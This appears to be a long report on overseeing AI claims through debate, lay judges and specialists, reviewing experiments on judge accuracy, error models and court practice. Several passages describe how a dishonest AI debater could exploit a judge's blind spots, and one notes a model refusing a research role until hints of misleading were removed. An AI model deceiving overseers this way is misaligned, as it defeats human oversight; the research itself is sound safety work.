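A more general model supposes that the judge is wrong about a fraction ε of possible questions and that nobody has a list of them. If there are a million possible questions and ε is 1%, she is wrong about 10,000, and a dishonest debater needs to find just one that decides the debate. The DNA experiment gives a possible example. Since 40% of the mock jurors thought the match was worthless, a debater defending a guilty man would try to make the debate depend on what the match proved.

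One defence is to plan for the worst-case errors by letting Bob overwrite the judge's answers to any questions he likes, up to a fraction ε, and accepting Alice's claim only if she can still win. If both debaters have unlimited power, she can win exactly when some argument for her claim survives every set of errors within that limit. To keep Bob's choices consistent, the protocol can save a copy of him at the start and ask it whether to overwrite each answer. Testing the copy on random questions shows whether it stays within the limit.

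It is unclear which set of questions ε should be a fraction of. A judge might be wrong about 1% of the questions people normally ask her, while trained debaters steer her towards strange questions that almost all fall within that 1%. Measuring ε on the questions debaters ask would be more relevant, but many of those have no known answers. Researchers could give a sample of them to a team with more time and expertise and count how often the judge disagrees with the team. The rule may also be too strict, because if only a few questions bear on a claim, Bob can overwrite all of them and Alice will lose even when she is right.

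UK AISI still lists systematic human error as a major problem for debate. It asks whether the estimator in a prover-estimator debate could block questions that exploit human biases. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* also includes good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate needs to work.

### Evidence that shares a weakness

A judge who gets every piece right may still combine the pieces wrongly. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes ten hypothetical research papers, each offering evidence that a new AI model is not secretly pursuing its own goals. If the papers are independent, together they are very reassuring. But they might all rely on the same theory of how models behave, and if that theory is wrong, all ten could be misleading.

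Suppose, for illustration, that each study has a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten do so is about one in ten million. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case every study will clear the model, dangerous or not. The chance that all ten clear a dangerous model is then at least 5%, roughly half a million times higher. A lay judge could confirm that each paper reports its results and uncertainty correctly and still miss this risk.

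OpenAI's original proposal was for one debater to summarise the evidence and the other to challenge any part of the summary. That works when the pieces combine by a simple operation such as addition, but related pieces of evidence can't just be added together. The second debater could dispute the subclaim that ten cited papers are independent, but the judge would then have to decide whether they are. She can check whether two papers used the same data, but she would need to know the field to recognise that they depend on the same unstated assumption.

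Comparing the papers two at a time may not be enough either. Suppose someone tosses two coins and records each result and whether they match. Knowing one of these three facts doesn't help you predict either of the others, but any two determine the third. Groups of studies can be related in the same way. Asking an AI system to choose a few key papers would make the combination easier to judge, but the overseer would then have to trust its choice. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* mentions a safety engineering technique in which people draw a network of how pieces of evidence depend on each other. A specialist could draw the network, and lay judges could check the simpler links.

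### Machine-checked proof

The work divides most cleanly in mathematics, because software can check every step of a proof. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs in November 2026 that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. Both came with versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs.

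The problem concerns the *permanent* of a square grid of numbers. To calculate it, one multiplies one number from each row, never using a column twice, and adds the products from every possible choice. For a grid with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the permanent is *ad* + *bc*, while the better-known determinant is *ad* − *bc*. A 20-by-20 grid has more than two quintillion of these products. The determinant has a shortcut, but the two proofs show that the permanent of a grid of ordinary numbers has none. They show that the number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

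Lean checks that each step of a proof follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier steps. An obfuscated argument cannot get past it, because it checks every step instead of relying on an opponent to find the bad one. A lay judge with instructions can run Lean on the file, make sure that the proof does not contain the word "sorry", which marks a step left unproved, and compare the axioms the proof uses with the standard list.

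Someone must still confirm that the formal statement means what people take "VP ≠ VNP" to mean, because Lean cannot check this. If the definition of VP had accidentally ruled out subtraction, for instance, Lean would have accepted a proof of a much weaker theorem under the same name. Detecting this takes a specialist, but she needs to read only the final statement and the definitions behind it, which are usually a small part of the formalization.

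The first version of the prover-estimator debate paper defined stability in a way that led to an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who are now among its authors found and fixed the error. A proof checker would have rejected the faulty theorem, but choosing a better definition took people who understood what stability was for.

The hospital's software update could benefit from the same division. An AI system might supply a formal proof that the repaired code never reads memory it shouldn't. Software can check the proof, and a security specialist can say whether reading that memory was how attackers got in. The question about frail patients and blood thinners can't be checked this way, because nobody can yet write "this trial's result applies to our patients" as a formal statement for a computer to prove.

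## What non-experts achieve when they judge AI arguments

Researchers have measured how often judges of AI debates reach the right answer, but mostly in short debates about a single question not split into subclaims. Some experiments used people as judges, and others used weaker AI models, which are cheap enough to judge thousands of debates but may not make the same mistakes as people.

The judge usually chooses between two answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A useful oversight method should make the judge more accurate than she would be by guessing, answering alone, or accepting everything the AI system says.

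### Stories the judge has not read

In 2022 Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could talk to an unreliable AI model did better on exam questions and questions about a long story than either the people or the model did alone. The experiment didn't use debate, so the result suggested that ordinary questioning might already be a workable form of oversight.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed those conversations and found a less encouraging explanation, which is that participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. If questioning the model had exposed its errors, longer conversations should have led to more right answers. But on the exam questions, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages before giving a right answer and 5.6 before giving a wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment,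 the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Someone who knows 40% of the answers, and defers to a model that is right on 70% of the others, scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 82% without catching any errors. Any advantage over using the model alone disappears once the model knows everything that person knows.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Hard questions probably cause both long conversations and wrong answers, and the pattern did not appear in the questions about the story.

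Debates about stories that the judge could not see gave stronger results. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, people served as both debaters and judges. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used AI models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. Weaker AI models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%.

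The debaters in both experiments could quote the story, and the judge could trust that the quotations were genuine. She could therefore settle many disputes by comparing a claim with a passage, which suits lay judges well. The debate format also matters. Carro and colleagues point out that earlier debates about stories from the same collection, with only one or two turns, had not helped human judges.

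*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested how far these gains extend, using only AI models as judges. Debate did better than consultancy, but compared with a judge answering the question alone, it helped mainly when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. Results were mixed on mathematics, logic and other questions with no hidden text. Part of debate's success with stories therefore comes from giving judges information they lacked.

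### Scientific facts few people know

Carro and colleagues tested people without hiding any text from them. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that many people have not heard of, such as images of black holes and mirror-image molecules. In one pair, one statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market, and the other was that it paid for research into such flights and concluded that they were not viable.

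Participants first chose between two general claims, for instance that people have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between the two specific statements, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. By design, about half the participants in each group started with the false general belief, which made the false specific statement more attractive.

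Ninety-two people answered a question, read a debate about it, and then answered it again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another 80 people questioned a single consultant instead, and their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The difference is clearest among the people who changed their minds.

| | Right at first, then switched | Wrong at first, then switched |
|---|---|---|
| After a debate | 4 of 38 | 19 of 54 |
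| After a consultancy | 18 of 41 | 16 of 39 |

After a debate, people who had been wrong were about three times as likely to switch answers as people who had been right. After a consultancy, the two groups were about equally likely to switch, so the consultant changed people's minds without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Consultancy also raised people's average confidence more, from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with 58 to 68 after a debate.

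People's final accuracy was less impressive than their improvement. Fifty-three of the 92 answers were right, which is only slightly better than guessing. Coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in eleven. Debate raised accuracy from 20% to 44% among the 45 people who began with the false general belief, but more than half of their answers were still wrong.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether people had learned something general from the debate. They asked 89 other people about a different statement on the same topic, and 58.4% were right after the debate, compared with 50.6% before it. Chance could explain that difference.

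Participants could not look anything up, which makes the task harder than real oversight, where anyone with a browser could quickly confirm that Concorde carried paying passengers. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and had no specialists check them, so the answer key may contain a few mistakes.

### Claims people already have opinions about

Many people feel strongly about COVID-19. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views of the disease and 34 sceptics to judge fact-checked claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. The AI debaters and consultants had the relevant scientific sources to cite, and the judges could ask questions.

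Debates raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy fell slightly with consultancies, from 61.4% to 60.0%. For people with mainstream views, final accuracy was 71% after a debate and 56% after a consultancy. For sceptics the figures were 69% and 64%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Consultancy did the most damage when the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. Judges gave up the right answer in about half of these 140 sessions (60% for people with mainstream views and 39% for sceptics). Sceptics who started with the wrong answer accepted a correct consultant's argument 72% of the time, almost as often as people with mainstream views (78%). Distrust seems to have protected sceptics from some bad advice without making them much less likely to accept good advice.

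Debate also made people's confidence more accurate than consultancy did. The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between the probability someone states and what turns out to be true (counted as 1 or 0), so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. A judge with no information could score 0.25 by always saying 50%, which is better than people did after listening to one consultant.

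Rahman and colleagues then had GPT-4o judge the same kind of claim while role-playing people with the participants' backgrounds and beliefs. GPT-4o was right 78.5% of the time after debates when it used these personas, compared with 69.8% without them and 70.1% for the human judges. This is weak evidence that models make better overseers, because GPT-4o was also the debater, so the judge was no weaker than the system it was judging. It may also have learned about many of the claims in training.

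A model told to believe something may also behave quite unlike a person who believes it. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold the false general belief, it chose the right specific statement 13% of the time before a debate and 8% after. People with the same false belief improved from 20% to 44%.

### When the judge knows what the AI thinks

Unlike these consultants, real AI systems are usually right, so people have good reason to believe them and the remaining errors are harder to catch. Recchia and colleagues therefore told their participants that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and let the AI give its own answer.

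In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The AI answered three of the four correctly. Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the AI, but they would have scored 75% by accepting every answer it gave.

Half the participants also read the AI's arguments for both answers before the conversation, much like a one-round debate. They scored 73% and the others 69%, but the analysis found no reliable benefit overall. The arguments did help when the AI was wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison. A bonus for questioning the AI well made no difference.

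Participants reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the AI got wrong, or 38%. Their overall score implies that they were right on about 82% of the questions it got right. They therefore gained about 9 percentage points by correcting the AI and lost about 13 by overruling it when it was right.

The same trade-off applies to any judge. Suppose an AI system is right with probability *a*, and the judge corrects a share *c* of its errors but wrongly overrules a share *e* of its right answers. Her accuracy is

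*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

which is higher than *a* only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *ae*. When the system is right 75% of the time, she must be more than three times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. When it is right 95% of the time, she must be more than 19 times as likely. Judges therefore have to become more discriminating as AI systems improve, or they will do more harm than good. An overseer who fears false acceptances much more than false rejections can tolerate a worse ratio, but she should know that she is paying for it in overall accuracy.

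Seven minutes of conversation per question may have been too little, so the second experiment gave people more time and internet access. The 106 participants, all freelancers, answered 48 questions each. For each question, they saw the AI's answer and then researched online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of things to look up, written by the same AI. People with the list were right 73% of the time, and people without it 74%. Specialists who reviewed the lists thought only about 40% of the suggestions would be useful to a non-expert, so better suggestions might have helped.

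Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%. The best two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 of the others. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answer held anyone back, but it evidently did not help the people who saw it much.

The research also made people more confident in the AI's answer when that answer was wrong, even in a group that earned $15 for each question they got right. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports what one already believes. A wrong legal answer may contain several true statements about the law, and each one that people confirm makes the answer look better, although none of them bears on the mistake.

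Another possible explanation is that the easiest material to find online is misleading on the questions the AI got wrong, so careful people would get them wrong too. Testing this would require a larger group to research the same questions without seeing the AI's answers.

Recording a first guess before seeing the AI's answer did not solve the problem, since all the participants had done so. Debate may not solve it either. An overseer who is deciding whether a powerful system is safe will know that the system's developer believes it is, and she may favour that side from the start. As of 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method did better than people who simply consulted a modern AI model that chose its own answer.

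### Panels of lay judges

A panel might do better than a single unreliable judge. Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and worked out how each group would have voted. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident judges, so that one person who felt sure could outvote two who hesitated, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%.

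Weighting the votes made only two more of the 72 groups correct. Voting itself improved accuracy about as much as expected, since three independent judges who are each right 60% of the time reach a correct majority about 65% of the time.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* warns that a majority vote can make slightly bad judgments worse, just as it can make slightly good ones better. In half of the 72 groups, most members had started with the false general belief. After the debate, the majority was right in 42% of those groups, compared with 83% of the others. An overseer who recruits people with the same background could easily assemble a panel where most members start with a false belief, without knowing it.

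Discussion did not measurably improve people's accuracy. In another experiment, people read a debate, answered, and then talked it over in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards. Deliberation had also done little for the mock jurors in the DNA trial. When the discussion partners were two AI models, people's accuracy rose by about three points, which could be chance.

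On panels of AI models, judges who were right also sometimes gave in to a majority that was wrong. Carro and colleagues gave some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 a true general belief and others a false one, then had groups of three discuss a debate. Copies in the minority gave in more often when they were right (26%) than when they were wrong (18%). Requiring the group to agree lowered its accuracy from 49% to 44%. In panels that mixed models from several companies, judges in the minority changed their minds more often when they were wrong than when they were right. These panels also had more varied personas, so it is unclear whether the variety of models or of personas helped. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven made no clear difference for any type of panel.

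People were somewhat more likely to be right when they were confident. Across two of the human experiments, 61% of all judgments made after a debate were right, compared with 74% of those made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. An overseer could use her confidence to decide what to escalate, provided that she has heard both sides, because hearing from a lone consultant raised people's confidence without improving their accuracy.

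### The threshold hypothesis

Irving and Askell suggested in 2019 that debate acts as an amplifier. A judge who is biased but willing to reconsider could reach better answers than she would alone, because an honest debater would point out her bias. A judge who accepts any evidence for what she already believes would reward debaters for supplying it and end up further from the truth. Debate would then help judges above some threshold of ability and mislead those below it. They called this an intuition and named two ways it could be wrong. Debate might have no clear effect across a wide middle range of ability, or the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges often fall below it.

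Some results with AI judges fit the idea that more capable judges benefit more from debate. In experiments by Khan and colleagues, debate helped GPT-4 Turbo a great deal and Claude 2.1 slightly, while the weaker GPT-3.5 showed no clear benefit. Carro and colleagues found that the accuracy of a small model, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72% to 48% after debates. But ability alone does not explain why two much stronger judges, which both started at about 85%, moved in opposite directions. GPT-5.2 rose to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance.

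*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives more specific conditions for when debate helps. In its experiments, one model solves a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and a second model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. Nothing is hidden from this judge. Debate helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check.

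A later post by the same team, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds mathematics and compares debate with two alternatives. In one, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, the judge also read its author's arguments for it, as in a consultancy. Each score below is an average of how well the judge identified right solutions and how well it identified wrong ones, with 1 as a perfect score, so a judge who approved everything would score badly.

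| Task | Judge | Solution alone | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Code | gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Code | Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
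| Mathematics | Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight rows as successes because debate beat consultancy. Debate clearly helped in only four of them compared with showing the judge the solution alone. In the fifth, gpt-oss-20B on mathematics, debate only avoided the harm done by consultancy's one-sided argument. The smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, scored lower on mathematics after a full debate than when it saw only the solution, as the threshold hypothesis would predict. Its score did not drop when it read only the critic's opening statement, so the later exchanges seem to have confused it.

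Where debate helped, it mostly stopped the judge from approving wrong solutions. The critic's opening statement produced almost all of the gain, and further rebuttals added nothing.

The team reviewed transcripts to see whether the judges checked anything for themselves. On code, gpt-oss-20B did so in 67% of the correct verdicts reviewed when it saw only the solution, but in 16% when it could also read the critic's opening. The judges that benefited from debate kept checking, at rates of 90% or more. Yet even Qwen3.5-35B, which gained from debate, depended heavily on the critic. Its *recall*, the share of relevant cases it identified, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Questions the critic gets wrong are probably harder, which explains some of the drop, but the later post concludes that judges may largely have been rubber-stamping a better critic.

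That makes it uncertain how much the judge's own checking contributes. In the two coding cases where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge and the judge also stopped checking, so Elasky and colleagues could not separate the two causes. Five pairs of models are also a small sample for a general rule.

It is also unclear whether the experiments tested debate, because the critic was free to agree with the solution. A commenter on the post objected that the setup was less a debate than a "scaffolded grader". The experiments support getting an independent check from a capable system, but they provide less evidence about a contest in which one side is trying to mislead.

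Nobody has run the same test with people, but it suggests what to measure. Before relying on a critic, an overseer could give the critic and her lay judges a set of solutions with known answers and check whether the critic outperforms the judges. She could also plant a few false criticisms and count how many the judges accept.

If human judges do have a threshold, it may be possible to find or train people above it. Irving and Askell hoped for "superjudges", like the amateur forecasters who predict world events better than many professionals year after year. So far there is little evidence on how to choose such people. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who were better with numbers answered slightly more questions correctly (a correlation of 0.25), but scores on a test of whether people override a tempting wrong answer did not predict who would do well.

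### Why it is hard to test non-programmers on code

Computer code seems well suited to testing non-experts, because running a program gives the right answer and most people cannot read code. In 2024 researchers at New York University tested five people who had no programming experience. Each judge saw a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output the program would produce. AI models argued for one or both answers, and the judge could use a search engine.

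The researchers ran two small pilots, with ten debates and ten consultancies in each. They then dropped the project because the models could not defend a wrong output convincingly on easy problems, and the models on both sides made too many mistakes on harder ones. Claude 3 Opus refused to take part if the instructions hinted at misleading anyone, so the researchers removed those hints. They also gave the dishonest side a forged record of the program's steps, which helped only a little.

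Judges often saw through a lone consultant who was defending the wrong answer. That would be good in real use, but it undermined the experiment, which was meant to test whether debate protects people from a system that can fool them. The researchers could not measure that protection when judges weren't being fooled, so they did not count the result against debate.

The judges also made little use of their search engine, visiting fewer than one website per session on average. An obvious tactic would have been to ask both models what to look up.

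Irving and Askell foresaw part of this problem. They wrote that a good test needs plausible false answers, and that an experiment with unpractised debaters might conclude that honest debaters win when a better liar would have beaten them. Newer models argue much better, but their training still causes problems. Carro and colleagues had to require each copy of Claude Opus 4.5 to keep to an assigned general position, because two models trained to be truthful might otherwise have drifted towards the same answer in different words.

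When Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive, judges became more accurate, because the honest debater improved too. But these debaters could quote the story they were arguing about. If there were no text to quote, extra skill might help the dishonest debater more than the honest one.

### The kinds of question the experiments cover

The evidence that lay people can judge AI debates well is strongest for questions that a quotation can settle. Questions that an AI system answers about a long contract or a test log are of this kind, as long as the judge can trust that the quotations are real and complete.

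On questions that require background knowledge, people have done better with two opposing AI systems than with one adviser, but their final accuracy was only about 58% on unfamiliar science and 70% on COVID-19. An overseer might use such judgments to decide what to examine next, but could not safely rely on them to approve a medical treatment. The experiments on law and medicine gave people a conversation, a pair of opposing arguments or a research list, but not a full debate with replies.

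For code, logic and mathematics, nearly all the evidence comes from AI judges. A model may miss a bug for a different reason than a person with no programming experience would, so these results are a poor guide to what such a person could do. They are more relevant to developers who plan to let weaker models supervise stronger ones.

Lay people in these experiments never had to decide whether a study's design could support its conclusion, and they never had to weigh values. The usual method of scoring judgments against an answer key does not work for values, because nobody has a key for what matters more. The human judges also saw short debates about whole questions. They did not have to answer the final question of a long recursive debate, after an AI system trained to win had searched for the question they were most likely to get wrong.

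A lay judge deciding whether a drug trial applies to a hospital's frail patients has little evidence to rely on. In the most similar experiments, which used medical questions, people would have done better on average by accepting the AI's answer.

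## What specialists add and how they fail

An overseer who cannot judge whether a drug trial applies to frail patients can ask a specialist who treats such patients. The specialist could make the decision, advise her, screen what she sees, or write criteria for her to apply, and courts use specialists in all four ways. How much the specialist helps depends on which of these jobs she assigns.

| The specialist's job | In court | For an AI claim | If the specialist is wrong |
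|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding | An engineer sits as a patent judge | A clinician rules on whether the trial applies | The mistake becomes the decision |
| Advising | A scientist reports to the court | A clinician explains frailty to the hospital's board | The board may notice, but it may also ignore good advice |
| Screening | A trial judge excludes unreliable testimony | A mediator removes misleading arguments from a debate | The lay judge never learns what is missing |
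| Writing criteria | A judge drafts the questions on a verdict form | A pharmacist writes a checklist for reports on drugs | The mistake recurs whenever someone uses the checklist |

### Deciding and advising

In eighteenth-century London, the judge Lord Mansfield often put commercial disputes before *special juries* of merchants, who already knew how traders used insurance and bills of exchange. England abolished nearly all special juries in 1949. Germany still uses specialists to decide whether patents are valid, and its Federal Patent Court hears these cases with three judges trained in science or engineering and two trained in law.

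Nobody has to teach specialist jurors the subject during the trial, but they may share the interests of the people they judge. A jury of merchants would be a good choice for deciding what a trade term means, but a poor one for judging a customer's complaint that the whole trade cheats.

An adviser leaves the decision with the court. In the 1990s a federal judge appointed four scientists to examine the claim that silicone breast implants had given thousands of women diseases of the immune system. In 1998 they reported finding no good evidence for it. The panel was close to the neutral board Learned Hand had wanted. A special master does similar work.

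Judges may not know which scientists to ask. The American Association for the Advancement of Science and Duke University's law school set up programmes to help judges find independent scientists, according to the National Research Council's *The Nature of Expert Evidence* (2002), a summary of a workshop of judges, lawyers and scientists.

### Daubert and the judge as gatekeeper

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal trial judges to assess whether scientific testimony is reliable before jurors hear it. It suggested five things to consider:

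- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and whether anyone has;
- whether it has been through peer review and publication;
- its known or potential error rate;
- whether standards control how people use it;
- whether scientists in the field generally accept it.

The trial judge who acts as gatekeeper is a specialist in law but usually a layperson in the science. Koehler (2019) calls the Court's guidance "sensible, but vague" and asks how a judge is supposed to know whether an error rate is low enough or a laboratory's controls are trustworthy. These are scientific questions, so he wants judges to look to the wider scientific community for answers.

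*Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001) reports a survey of 400 state judges, who overwhelmingly supported their gatekeeping role. Only 5% clearly understood falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be open to a test it could fail, and 4% clearly understood error rates. *The Hidden Daubert Factor* (2014) notes that judges use the error rate less often than the other Daubert factors. In the years after Daubert, judges still tended to rely on general acceptance, which lets them defer to a field without examining its methods.

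More recent research is somewhat more encouraging. According to CSAFE (2025), a research centre for forensic statistics, judges with more training in forensic science were more likely to see themselves as gatekeepers and reported excluding more evidence. This is an improvement only if they excluded the right evidence, and we can't judge that from the number of exclusions.

A judge who wrongly excludes an expert's testimony can end a lawsuit. If a plaintiff needs that testimony to prove that a chemical made her ill, the judge may rule against her without a trial, and an appeals court will usually defer to the decision to exclude it. One participant in the National Research Council workshop feared that judges would screen evidence too strictly because they knew that jurors might defer to evidence the jurors did not understand.

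### Screening what AI debaters say

Courts also keep out some relevant evidence because jurors are likely to misuse it. Under federal Rule 403, a judge may exclude evidence if the danger that it will mislead or confuse the jury substantially outweighs its value. Other rules limit what lawyers can say about a person's character, past convictions or religious beliefs.

In 2020 the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed borrowing such rules for AI debate. Developers could train the debaters not to use certain kinds of argument, or a mediator could remove those arguments before the judge saw them. Courts have had centuries to learn which arguments mislead people, so their rules are a sensible place to start, though some address problems that AI debaters may not have.

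A mediator with no training could enforce some rules, such as removing a quotation that does not appear in its source or an attack on the other debater's motives. Removing misleading arguments takes someone who knows the subject, and a mediator who gets it wrong could delete the honest side's best point. An overseer could test a mediator by running debates on questions with known answers, with and without the mediator's screening, and comparing how often the judges are right. The overseer should also keep the deleted arguments so that a second specialist can examine a sample.

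### Writing criteria for others to apply

Specialists can write the criteria for judging AI claims, which influences the judgments without deciding them, much as drafting a verdict form influences a court case. An AI model can then apply those criteria thousands of times.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* describes how the company Forum AI built such a system for news. Senior experts examined AI answers and explained their judgments, which a small team turned into written standards. One standard separates state-controlled outlets from broadcasters such as the BBC, which receive public money but make their own editorial decisions. Other experts then labelled examples, and the developers adjusted an AI judge until its labels matched the experts'.

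On new examples, this judge largely agreed with the experts about which sources were bad, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two AI coding agents that wrote their own criteria scored 0.03 and 0.30. But the experts' categories defined what counted as a bad source, and the agents never saw the experts' labels. The comparison therefore shows that the agents could not guess the experts' standards, but it doesn't show whether those standards were right.

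The developers concede that a different panel of equally qualified people might have set different standards. They also argue that AI companies cannot credibly evaluate their own products, and the same objection applies to Forum AI's evaluation of its own judge.

*Xpertbench* (2026), from the technology company ByteDance, uses more detailed criteria. Most of its tasks come with 15 to 40 statements about what a good answer must contain, each either true or false of a given answer. An AI model drafts the statements, a specialist revises them, and a second specialist reviews the result. When an AI judge used these criteria to compare answers, it agreed with experts 52 percentage points more often than it disagreed, which means it agreed about 76% of the time if there were no ties.

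Specialists save time when a model drafts the list, but they may correct the items on it without noticing what is missing. To catch omissions, an overseer could ask one specialist to write a list from scratch and compare the two.

### What specialists know that others cannot look up

In 2023 David Rein and colleagues used GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, to compare experts with skilled people from other fields. The experts, who had or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field, got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised in hindsight. The others got 34%, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing among the four options would average 25%.

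The gap is partly by design, because the researchers wanted questions that only experts could answer. Even so, it shows that intelligence, time and a search engine are a poor substitute for training on some questions. The experts also missed about a third of the questions in their own fields, which matters to an overseer.

Most oversight involves criticising someone's work rather than answering exam questions. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists assess 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The journals' reviewers wrote some of the criticisms, and three AI models from late 2025 wrote the rest. The scientists decided whether each criticism was correct and, if so, whether it mattered and had enough evidence.

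| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Weakest human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The models could raise at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers averaged almost nine. Kim and colleagues think this limit made the test harder for the models, but it may have helped them in the last column, because a reviewer who can make only five points will leave out the trivial ones.

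The best human reviewers were still correct more often than the models. The models' errors often came from gaps in knowledge of a subfield's usual practices, and a lay judge would be unlikely to notice such errors. The weakest human reviewers were wrong about one criticism in five, so the choice of specialist mattered as much as the choice between a person and a model.

A single specialist also misses a lot. A second human reviewer raised only about 26% of the criticisms that the first had raised, so one reviewer's silence about a problem is weak evidence that the problem doesn't exist. All three models together raised 46% of a human reviewer's criticisms. But two criticisms of the same paper made the same point 21% of the time when they came from different models, compared with 3% when they came from different people. A second human reviewer would therefore usually add more new criticisms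 than a second model.

### How often specialists agree

Two scientists independently assessed the criticisms of 27 of the papers. They agreed about whether a criticism was correct 86% of the time, but about whether it was significant only 60% of the time. The 86% is only slightly above chance, because the scientists considered nearly nine in ten criticisms correct, and two people who gave that answer at random nine times in ten would agree about 80% of the time.

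The figures below measure agreement on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The first three come from Kim and colleagues and the rest from Forum AI's news experts. The two groups used slightly different formulas.

| Question | Agreement between two experts |
|---|---|
| Is this criticism of a paper correct? | 0.28 |
| How significant is it? | 0.31 |
| Does it have enough evidence behind it? | 0.12 |
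| What type of source does this AI answer cite? | 0.83 |
| Does a state control the outlet? | 0.69 |
| Is the answer politically neutral? | 0.72 |
| If not, which way does it lean? | 0.65 |

Kim and colleagues prefer a measure that is less sensitive to lopsided answers, and by that measure agreement about correctness is 0.82. The choice of measure matters less when we look only at specialists' objections. The published figures imply that when one scientist called a criticism wrong, the other agreed only about 36% of the time, assuming both were equally strict. An overseer who dismissed a warning because one specialist thought it mistaken would often have found that a second specialist disagreed.

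The news experts agreed more, probably because they applied detailed written standards to narrower questions. The standards may have made their judgments consistent without making them correct.

Specialists who make decisions also disagree with each other. In 2014 and 2021, the machine learning conference NeurIPS gave about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Kim and colleagues recount that one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. The conference accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, so a second committee choosing at random would have rejected about three-quarters of those papers. The committees shared some sense of quality, but whether a paper was accepted also depended heavily on luck.

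Patent law provides another test, because in Markman the Supreme Court expected trial judges to interpret patents better than juries. In 2005 Kimberly Moore found that the appeals court for patent cases had rejected trial judges' readings of about a third of the terms it reviewed. Later research found that the rate then fell. In 2008 David Schwartz found no sign that judges who had interpreted more patents were reversed less often.

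A reversal shows only that two courts disagreed, and the losing side is most likely to appeal when the question is close. Still, Schwartz's result is a reason not to assume that practice alone makes a specialist reliable. A trial judge may wait years to learn whether the appeals court agrees with him, and most of his rulings never reach it.

### Mistakes that a whole profession shares

*Up to the Courts* quotes a judge who asked a forensic expert for the error rate of his method. The expert answered that it was zero, because every defendant he had testified against had been convicted. The convictions could not be used to test the method, because his testimony had helped produce them. A hospital's security team would make the same mistake if it assumed that every update it had approved was safe to approve.

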